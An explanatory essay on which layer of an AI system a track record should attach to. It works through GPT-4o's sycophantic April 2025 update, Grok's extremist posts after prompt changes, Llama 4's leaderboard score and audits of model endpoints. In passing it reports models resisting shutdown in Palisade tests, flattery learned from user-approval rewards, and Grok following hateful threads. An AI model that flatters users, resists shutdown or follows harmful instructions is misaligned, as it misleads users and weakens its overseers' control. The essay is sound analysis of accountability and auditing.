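# What an AI track record should attach to: weights, version name, deployed system or persona

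## What a track record is for, and what it could attach to

A track record is the stored history of what something did. People use track records to predict conduct, hold someone to account and decide whom to deal with. A lender reads a credit file, an employer calls a previous employer, and a buyer checks a seller's ratings. Each assumes that the party they are dealing with is the same one the history describes. That assumption is harder to apply to AI, because what a user meets under a single name is made of several parts, which different companies control and replace at different times. A track record can attach to any one part or to several together, and the choice affects what people can predict from it and whom they can hold to account.

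### People and software

We rarely have to ask what a person's track record should attach to, because body, memory, character and legal name stay together, and a record under any one of them leads to the rest. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces the major identity systems back to the continuity of a living body, since fingerprint checks, birth certificates and passports all presuppose one persisting subject. Philosophers have long tied this continuity to responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, John Locke called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit.

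The bundle fails to identify one person so rarely that such cases make the news. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father. Neither man would admit to it, and the court ordered both to pay child support.

Software has nothing that holds the bundle together. Anyone with a trained model's files can copy them and run the copies side by side, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that even one copy can give different answers to the same input. No physical object marks the boundary either, since a single conversation may move between chips in several data centres. Arbel and colleagues also describe an agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) that receives a newer model, then new instructions, then a new conversation, until nothing of the original remains.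 This is the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank. Copying adds a problem that employers don't have with job applicants. If someone copies an agent with an excellent record and gives the copies different work, it is unclear which of them may show the record.

### The layers of one agent

A hypothetical twelve-person firm sells bicycles online and wants a program to answer its customers. It cannot afford to train a model, so it rents one from a large AI company, the provider, and calls it "Robin" on its website. The firm is the *operator*, the person or organisation that configures and runs the system.

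The lowest layer is the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The bicycle firm never holds them. They stay on the provider's machines, and identical weights can run in many places at once, for this firm and for thousands of others. The firm's software requests the model by its name, called a *version string*. Some version strings refer to a dated snapshot, which the provider means to keep fixed. Others are aliases, such as "latest", and the provider may change the model behind an alias without any action by the firm.

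The firm then writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. In it, the firm tells the model to sign as Robin, be cheerful, and grant refunds within thirty days of purchase. The model runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts (also called a harness in testing). Robin's scaffold looks up orders and can issue refunds up to a fixed sum. It also controls what information reaches the model at any moment. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a formal model of why this matters, in which a rule can be stored without being active. A privacy rule, for instance, becomes active when it appears in the current system prompt, in a document that the scaffold has retrieved, or as a flag in the current state. Likewise, the bicycle firm's refund policy may be stored in a folder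 that the scaffold never opens.

*Safeguards* are filters and classifiers outside the weights that block or reroute some requests and answers. The provider runs some of them, and the firm may add its own. The *deployed system* is the combination of weights, system prompt, scaffold, safeguards and serving software that the user interacts with.

Customers would instead describe Robin, a *persona*, meaning the character a model presents, with its typical manner and values. One set of weights can present several personas. *The Pando Problem* gives the example of a polite, helpful character called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud, both of which the same weights could support. The same persona can also run on different weights. The bicycle firm could switch to another provider's model, keep the name and the cheerful tone, and perhaps hear no complaints.

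Finally, Robin may be holding forty conversations at once on a busy Saturday. Each is an *instance*, one run of a model with its own context. Instances that share weights are also called copies. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to one context window (the text available to the model) and the user who began it, which usually means one chat session. Under this definition, even asking for a new answer to the same question starts a new instance.

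There is no agreement on which of these the customer is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, is more reserved, holding that one can establish exactly which technical processes produced a reply and still not know which of them, if any, is the interlocutor. Published schemes of identity levels also draw their lines in different places. A record keeper can leave much of this open, because a track record has practical purposes and one can ask which unit serves them.

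### Three jobs that pull apart

Suppose Robin promises a customer a full refund on a bicycle bought fourteen months ago, and the firm refuses to pay. The right place to record this depends on what the record is for. Shoemaker (2005), in *Personal identity and ethics*, similarly found that for human beings, responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future may each relate to personal identity in a different way.

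The next customer wants to predict whether Robin's promises will hold. Economists who study reputation distinguish two things such a customer might be learning about. The first, which Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) call pure hidden information in *Seller Reputation*, is a fixed quality that buyers gradually discover, as audiences do with a finished film. The second is pure hidden action, where the seller chooses afresh each time. A restaurant owner, for example, can buy good ingredients or cheap ones, and reputation is then a belief about what the owner will choose, given that diners can stay away. Most real sellers combine the two. Robin does too, but the fixed and chosen parts are split in an unusual way. The frozen weights are like the film, while the firm and the provider are like the restaurant owner, because they can change what surrounds the weights or replace them.

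The best unit for prediction is whatever combination produced the promise and will still be in place tomorrow. If a vaguely worded refund instruction caused the promise, that unit is the deployed system, and a florist who rents the same model with different instructions can learn little from the episode. The florist can learn much more if the cause was a tendency in the weights to give in to insistent people.

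A record may also be used to make consequences reach whatever caused the conduct. Arbel and colleagues call the identification this requires "thick", and explain it with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna takes the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's misdeeds and give away her assets before a court can seize them, so only a penalty on both will work. They conclude that the unit that bears the consequences has to match the unit that has the goals.

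This argument assumes that AI agents have goals and adjust to sanctions, which many legal scholars reject. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues cite as an opponent, holds that the law need only settle how to divide rights and duties among humans. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, and that the humans behind an agent often cannot foresee or watch what it does. There is little evidence about what an agent's goals attach to. Arbel and colleagues point to 2025 tests in which Palisade Research told models that the machine about to shut down held their only copy. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more, possibly because they count their copies as themselves, but possibly because they react to dramatic wording.

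The bicycle shop doesn't have to resolve the dispute, but it does need to match the consequence to the cause. Closing the conversation in which Robin made the promise achieves nothing, because that instance has finished anyway and the next one starts from the same prompt. Rewriting the prompt helps if the prompt was at fault. If the weights were at fault, only the provider can repair them, though the shop can contain the damage by limiting refunds in the scaffold.

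The angry customer wants to know who is responsible, not how Robin tends to behave. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must tie transactions to identifiable clients. For this purpose, the record should attach to the firm, which has a registered address. A record attached to the persona wouldn't identify anyone responsible, and one attached to the weights would identify a provider that had no part in the refund policy. The responsible party may not help, since anyone who might be liable has a reason to hide the link, and starting another instance under a borrowed name is far easier than stealing a human identity. Arbel and colleagues open with a story in which investigators of an intrusion find a log entry from an agent that gives its name as a Claude model, complete with build number, but nobody claims the agent.

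A record keeper could plausibly file the refund under the deployed system for the next customer, under the prompt or the weights for whoever has to fix the fault, or under the firm for the customer who is owed money. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to ask what a reputation is "for", and the advice also applies to record keepers.

### Four tests for a unit

The tests below are a working method for comparing candidate units across cases. Each has some support in the literature, but they are not an established standard.

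A track record should cover things that behave alike, because otherwise the history of one is a poor guide to the next. Chan and colleagues note that instances of one system can diverge because users instruct them differently, attackers hijack some of them, or some malfunction. Behaving alike means having similar rates of good and bad conduct under similar conditions. It doesn't require identical replies, since even a single instance may answer a repeated question differently.

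*Can an outsider recognise the unit?* Robin's customers see a name and a manner, but not the weights, the prompt or, usually, the version string. The name and manner may mislead them. Loi separates recognising a character from identifying its bearer, because a human parodist or a rival model can sound like Claude, and Claude can follow an instruction to sound like something else. He also leaves open whether people recognise a real and stable character or just react to stock phrases. He proposes blind trials with the branding and catchphrases removed, but his paper is theoretical and reports no results. A name that software transmits is no safer, because any attacker can put the same string into a request, as Chan and colleagues observe.

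The unit should gather enough observations to show how often misconduct occurs. A count of incidents means little without the *exposure*, the number of runs, tasks or hours in which misconduct could have occurred. Three false promises in 300 conversations is a rate 1,000 times higher than three in 300,000.

*Can someone easily discard the unit after misconduct?* The classic treatment is Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999). In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 1 each; someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the victim with −1; two cheats earn nothing. While names are permanent, a mild rule sustains full cooperation: players cooperate with newcomers and refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails once new names are free, because a player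 can cheat, register again, be treated well as a newcomer and collect 2 every round instead of 1. A harsher rule, under which everybody permanently stops cooperating after a single offence, works in theory, but one honest mistake is enough to end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where mistakes occasionally happen, no arrangement does substantially better than making newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned some trust.

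The firm could rename Robin in an afternoon and write a new system prompt in minutes, whereas training new weights is expensive and dissolving the firm is a nuisance that leaves a paper trail. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, describe a subtler option, keeping different names for different audiences, so the firm might show one persona to the public and another to the trade. They argue that people still want esteem under a name they have built up, so online reputations are not worthless. Friedman and Resnick likewise report that eBay sellers went out of their way to collect good comments. The firm might therefore keep the name "Robin" while it is an asset and drop it soon after it stops being one. With software, the problem also arises innocently, because providers replace models to improve them, and under a strict version-by-version record people would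 have reason to distrust each improved model as a newcomer.

### Narrow units and broad ones

These tests conflict, especially the first and third. A narrow unit, such as one deployed system between two edits of its prompt, is fairly uniform but has little history, while a broad one, such as every use of a given set of weights, has an enormous history, only some of which is relevant.

Suppose Robin makes a false promise in one conversation out of 1,000, and the firm edits the prompt and opens a new file. The first 50 conversations have about a 95 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 50) of containing no false promise, so a clean file of that length would look much the same if Robin were perfect. After 5,000 conversations the chance of a clean file is under 1 per cent, so readers can begin to tell the two cases apart, but a small firm may have edited its prompt several times by then.

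Broadening the file solves that problem but introduces a different error. Suppose 100 shops rent the same model and have equal traffic. Ninety-nine never issue a false promise, and one, because of a careless prompt, issues a false promise in one of every ten conversations. The pooled rate is again one in 1,000. That is correct for the group as a whole, but it overstates the rate for ninety-nine shops and understates it a hundredfold for the other.

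Aviation keeps records at more than one level. A tail number leads to the history of a particular aircraft, and Chan and colleagues note that it can also lead to maintenance records for the systems inside. They suggest that an AI system's identifier could similarly link to incidents at several levels, from one instance up to all versions of a system. With records at several levels, the record keeper doesn't have to commit to just one, but readers still have to decide how much to rely on the broad record when the narrow one is nearly empty. That depends partly on the statistics of pooling and partly on how much behavior actually changes when one layer changes and the others stay the same.

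## When the model behind a name changes: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the weights behind GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then restored the old ones within a week. The name stayed the same throughout. Anyone keeping a track record under "GPT-4o" would have combined results from at least two models, without knowing when one replaced the other.

### What OpenAI changed, and how it undid the change

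OpenAI gave the details in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI counted five major updates since then. Each involved new training, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

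OpenAI began rolling out the new GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the model called users brilliant and even divine, and asked when OpenAI would explain how the model differed from one day to the next. OpenAI hadn't actively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

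The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI ran its standard test sets, then an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users approved of it, but their approval was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, since people will probably rate a model well if it flatters them.

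By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was behaving unacceptably. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it could do quickly, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What a GPT-4o file would have contained

Suppose an independent reviewer kept one file on GPT-4o. On 23 April, the file would have covered almost a year of behavior by several successive models. During the rollout, as in the A/B test, two people asking the same question could have reached different models under the same name. Over the weekend, the old entries described a model that ChatGPT users could no longer reach under that name. After the rollback, those entries became relevant again, and the new complaints were about a model OpenAI had withdrawn.

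A running total would have hidden most of this. Suppose GPT-4o gave a harmfully flattering answer in 1 per cent of conversations before the update and in 5 per cent during four days of it, with equal traffic every day. Over 350 days, the overall rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. These rates are invented, but with any similar numbers a reader of the total would miss a fivefold increase. Splitting the record by version would reveal the increase, and even a few days would supply plenty of conversations because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The reviewer would still need OpenAI to say when each version started. Sunday's prompt edit adds another boundary, because for about a day some users had the new weights with different instructions.

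The episode also belongs in OpenAI's own track record, where it remains relevant after the rollback. OpenAI withdrew the weights, but the people and procedures that had approved them would also approve the next update. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before launch, to treat faults of personality and honesty as reasons to stop a release, and to announce even subtle updates. Whether OpenAI keeps those promises is better evidence of how the next update will go than how any earlier GPT-4o behaved.

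### Aliases, snapshots and routers

Software developers who rent a model can specify it more exactly than ChatGPT users can, because they choose between an alias and a dated snapshot. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) compares model names with the labels in Git, which programmers use to store versions of their code. A Git branch name follows the newest work, as an alias does. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a different identifier. Dated snapshots fall between the two, because a developer couldn't tell from the name if the provider changed the model.

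Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable over some context, such as a period, a region or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration throughout. A claim about a model is "bound" if the model's name is stable wherever people will rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may still be true. If a researcher measured GPT-4o's flattery on 20 April and a colleague got a different result on 26 April, they couldn't tell from the name alone whether the first measurement was wrong, their methods differed, or the model had changed.

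Providers handle model names differently. OpenAI documents that its developer alias "gpt-4o" points to a snapshot from August 2024, and Ristea and Mavroudis found metadata consistent with this in spring 2026. ChatGPT, meanwhile, ran what Willison (2025) calls a custom GPT-4o, which received the five updates. A developer and a ChatGPT user could thus both have complained about "GPT-4o" and meant different weights. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, sometimes redirects a name to an entirely different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's public changelog, which records that on 29 January requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 began going to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The old name includes a version number, and a developer who missed the changelog would have had no reason to think it was no longer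 accurate.

A router goes further and chooses a model separately for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router decided whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model would answer. Gateways, which resell access to many companies' models, can also send requests for one named model to several different models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls it "substitution" when all of the requests go to a different model and "routing dilution" when only some do, and notes that either may result from misconfiguration, cost control or misrepresentation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found evidence consistent with false claims at some of their endpoints (the addresses that receive customers' requests).

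Even when a company routes requests honestly, the resulting record is hard to use. Suppose a router sends 90 per cent of requests to a model that errs once in 1,000 answers and 10 per cent to one that errs once in 50. The record under the shared name will show about 3 errors per 1,000 answers. If the company later sends half the requests to each model, the rate will rise to 10.5 per 1,000, although neither model has changed.

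### The Llama 4 leaderboard

In the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick received credit for a different model's performance. The website LMArena ranks models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta promoted Maverick's launch with an LMArena score that placed it second, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that score, and Meta released different weights to the public. Meta said in its announcement that the version was experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made this clearer. LMArena later added the released model to the ranking, where it placed far lower.

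The votes were real and were a fair record of the model people had voted on. The mistake came from shortening its name. The leaderboard entry was labelled "experimental", but people left that word out when they discussed how well "Maverick" had done. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of the ranking was relying on the record of a model they could not get.

### One version string, uneven service

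A fixed snapshot solves the GPT-4o problem only if the provider also runs it consistently. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded answers from several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to infrastructure alone, so even customers who had chosen a specific model got worse answers.

On 5 August Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. In the third, a bug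 in the compiler, which translates a model's operations into chip instructions, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Some customers were affected much more than others, which the average figures don't show. If a customer's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, and about 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service were affected much less, with the same fault peaking at 0.18 per cent of requests. Two honest reviewers could therefore have reported very different experiences with Sonnet 4 in the same week.

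Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. User reports eventually prompted the investigation, although at first they were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

OpenAI may also be making smaller changes to how it serves its models all the time. It has attached a code called *system_fingerprint* to its models' answers, which it says identifies the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 names between March and May 2026, sending the same prompt with the same settings each time. Each of the four dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of a snapshot's answers. They conclude that the code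 can't serve as a stable reference. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and a change of hardware or software might be enough to alter it, so the variation isn't evidence that the weights changed.

### How outsiders can test an endpoint

An outsider can check for changes by sending the same prompts on different dates and comparing the answers. Models vary their wording from run to run, so the tests compare many answers from each date.

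Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method that later audits use as a benchmark. The auditor collects answers from the endpoint and from a reference, which may be published weights running on a trusted machine or the same endpoint at an earlier date. For any two answers to the same prompt, similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The test then calculates, up to a scaling factor:

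distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint answers − 2 × average similarity between the two collections

If both collections come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If answers match at 20 positions on average within each collection but at only 15 across them, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. To judge whether 10 is large, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often the distance is 10 or more.

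In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's median chance of detecting a real change was 77.4 per cent. The changes included compressing the weights to save money and adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The answers from eleven differed from those of the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the company had substituted another model. Different answers were not always worse. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

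*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method for regular monitoring. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities shift slightly even after a single step of further training. The researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour, over more than four months in total, and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no independent confirmation of these changes, and the providers that replied would not give details. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, supplied the necessary probabilities.

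None of the suspected changes occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although about six would have been likely during the monitoring at the average rate across all providers. One of these endpoints was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 system codes. The two studies cover different months, and the monitoring ignored small shifts, but together they suggest that many configuration changes barely affect the output. The researchers did detect a change in the GPT-4o that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service.

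Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoided the need for probabilities by finding prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so an endpoint that used to alternate between two replies starts giving only one. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including Together AI's redirected Mistral name. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) also compared answers to fixed prompts over time. They found that stability differed substantially between companies hosting the same model, and within a single company's service.

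A greater difficulty is that honest companies run the same model with different randomness settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this by adjusting for any shift across the whole batch of answers, then counting individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting, with 200 requests, that a provider had replaced a tenth of the traffic. In the company's comparison, two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method, detected none of the replacements. But *API-TAIL* almost completely missed an older Qwen model standing in for a newer one when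 the older model was served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

These methods mostly examine text, but an agent's record is often about its actions. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which tools a model uses in a given situation. Small edits to the prompt rarely change this. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its developers' tests.

Closed models such as GPT-4o are harder to audit. *API-TAIL* requires the auditor to run the advertised model locally, which is impossible when the provider keeps the weights private. An outsider can still compare a closed endpoint's current outputs with its past ones, but this shows only that something changed. A provider could also defeat the comparison by recognising the test prompts and tuning its answers to them. Ruling that out would require the provider to cooperate, for instance by issuing a signed identifier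 for each configuration.

### What to file under a version string

A dated snapshot is a reasonable heading for conduct that comes from the weights, such as a tendency to give in to insistent customers. It collects observations from many operators, and a developer can see it in the request. An alias is a poor heading unless each entry is dated, because older entries may describe a model that has since been replaced. Aliases also reverse the problem of cheap pseudonyms, in which someone escapes a bad record by taking a new name. A provider can keep a popular alias's good reputation while putting an untested model behind it.

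For Robin, the bicycle shop's assistant, a useful entry would give the exact version string, the company hosting the model, and the time. The time matters because the explanation for a fault often comes after the complaints. Once Anthropic had published its postmortem, a shop with dated complaints about Sonnet 4 could mark those from August and early September as possible serving faults. With only a total, it would have to count them all against the model.

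Robin's entry would also need a copy of the system prompt, because the version string stays exactly the same when the shop edits it.

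## When the instructions change: Grok in 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on X, Musk's social network, can tag @grok under a post to get a public reply, or talk to it privately. Businesses can pay to use the model in their own software. In May and July 2025, the public bot posted extremist or off-topic political material for hours at a time, and both times xAI blamed the instructions given to the model. By its own account, xAI changed only those instructions and kept the same weights, whereas OpenAI had replaced the weights behind GPT-4o and kept the name.

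### What xAI changed, and when

Trouble with Grok's prompt began in February, when users noticed a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI left the prompt visible. Fortune (2025) reports that a senior engineer blamed a recently hired employee, and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out.

On 14 May Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics got one of these replies, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The episode lasted a few hours. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot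 introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose the wording or name the person. Grok gave users a version of the wording, but language models often invent such details.

The same month, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI did not say whether the 14 May edit was responsible. A record keeper therefore couldn't tell whether to enter one fault or two. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, review every change to them and monitor the bot around the clock.

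Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling the bot not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Fortune (2025) compares that line with the prompt of two months earlier, which had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream sources. On Tuesday 8 July the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company also froze the bot's account on X, though Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* says people could still chat with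 Grok privately.

xAI later blamed different text. In the timeline given by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back a set of retired instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Willison quotes the three lines that xAI singled out. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that these lines made the bot follow the drift of a thread, including any hate speech in it, when it should have refused. A week after the incident xAI went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, so the company apparently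 believed its own diagnosis.

xAI both trained the model and operated the bot, so these episodes belong in its record as an operator, whatever they imply about the weights. It lost control of its own prompt three times in five months, the last time after promising stricter reviews. Anyone relying on @grok had good reason to expect a fourth.

### Whether the weights stayed the same

xAI said that the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). There is some indirect support for this. The blogger Zvi, in *No, Grok, No*, found no reports of the private version misbehaving that week, which is what one would expect if the fault lay in instructions that only the public bot received. But the same pattern would appear if the public bot ran on different weights.

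There were also reasons for doubt. In June Musk had said that he would use a new Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). On 8 July the bot's own account said that xAI could quickly "update the model where training could be improved". Tangermann's *Elon Boasts of Grok’s Incredible Cognitive Power* cites a former insider who told The Information that the underlying model was probably sound, but that a new version on X lacked basic controls that developers usually add after the first long stage of training. Zvi suspected that further training was involved, and Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thought the cause was probably a bad prompt combined with new training data.

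The 16-hour window may not cover all of Grok's offensive replies either. Zvi says that Grok made insinuations about Jewish executives in Hollywood before the MechaHitler posts. If it made any of them before the night of 7 July, the retired instructions can't explain them.

None of this proves that xAI changed the weights. Musk was describing plans for a future model, and the insider is anonymous. But xAI released no evidence that would let anyone confirm that the weights stayed the same in May and July, so that claim rests on the company's word. The rest of this section assumes it is true, because the harder question remains even then.

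### Bad instructions or a weak model

Suppose the bicycle shop is thinking of running Robin on the same Grok weights, with its own system prompt. Should it care about July?

It could reasonably say no. The shop wouldn't use xAI's instructions, and its customers rarely open a conversation with hate speech. The Decoder reports that a business version of Grok, which runs without the X prompts, answered political questions much more neutrally than the public bot and about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini. On this view, the fault lies with one deployed system and its operator, and doesn't count against other products that use the same weights.

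The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame the prompt. He argued that no system prompt tweak could push other companies' models into Nazism, so if one did this to Grok, xAI had been more careless about safety when building the model. Zvi was also "very confident" that the published "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Neither reported testing this. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, Musk blamed "a system prompt regression", but also said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a fault in the model rather than the prompt.

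Bicking's argument should worry the shop more than the word "MechaHitler" suggests, because two of the three lines xAI blamed are ordinary customer-service advice to match the customer's tone and sound human. If Grok's weights make it follow that advice by agreeing with whatever an angry customer says, Robin has a problem too, though the harm would probably be milder and involve refunds.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data. Most large models therefore have some capacity to produce such text, but they may differ in how well later training suppresses it.

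Testing each of several models with each of several prompts would separate these explanations. Suppose testers send the same 10,000 posts to Grok and to a rival model, first with a plain prompt and then with xAI's three lines, and count the extremist replies. The figures below are invented.

| Explanation | Grok, plain prompt | Grok, July lines | Rival, plain prompt | Rival, July lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
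| The lines would corrupt any model | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Grok gives way unusually easily | 1 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok misbehaves under any prompt | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, both sides are partly right. Removing the lines fixes Grok's behavior, as xAI said, but a rival model given the same lines would barely have misbehaved. The weights then deserve a mark against them for how easily they give way to such instructions, and this should count more heavily against products with similar instructions than against those with very different ones.

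xAI did part of this work. It said that it had run "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt to see which of them matter. Its published account gives no counts, and tests on Grok alone can't distinguish the first row from the second. The screenshots that circulated on X don't help much either. Users had unlimited attempts to provoke the bot and shared the worst results, and Zvi warns that some posts contained invisible instructions.

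### What experiments have found

New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to the rentable version of Grok, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on X at different dates. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports thousands of responses. With the 11 July prompt, answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An average across all 41 questions would have hidden much of this change, because the two shifts partly cancel out.

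Some individual answers reversed. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said the data pointed to the left. The test is good evidence that a few lines of text can change Grok's politics. But it measured political slant, and a model can lean left or right without praising Hitler.

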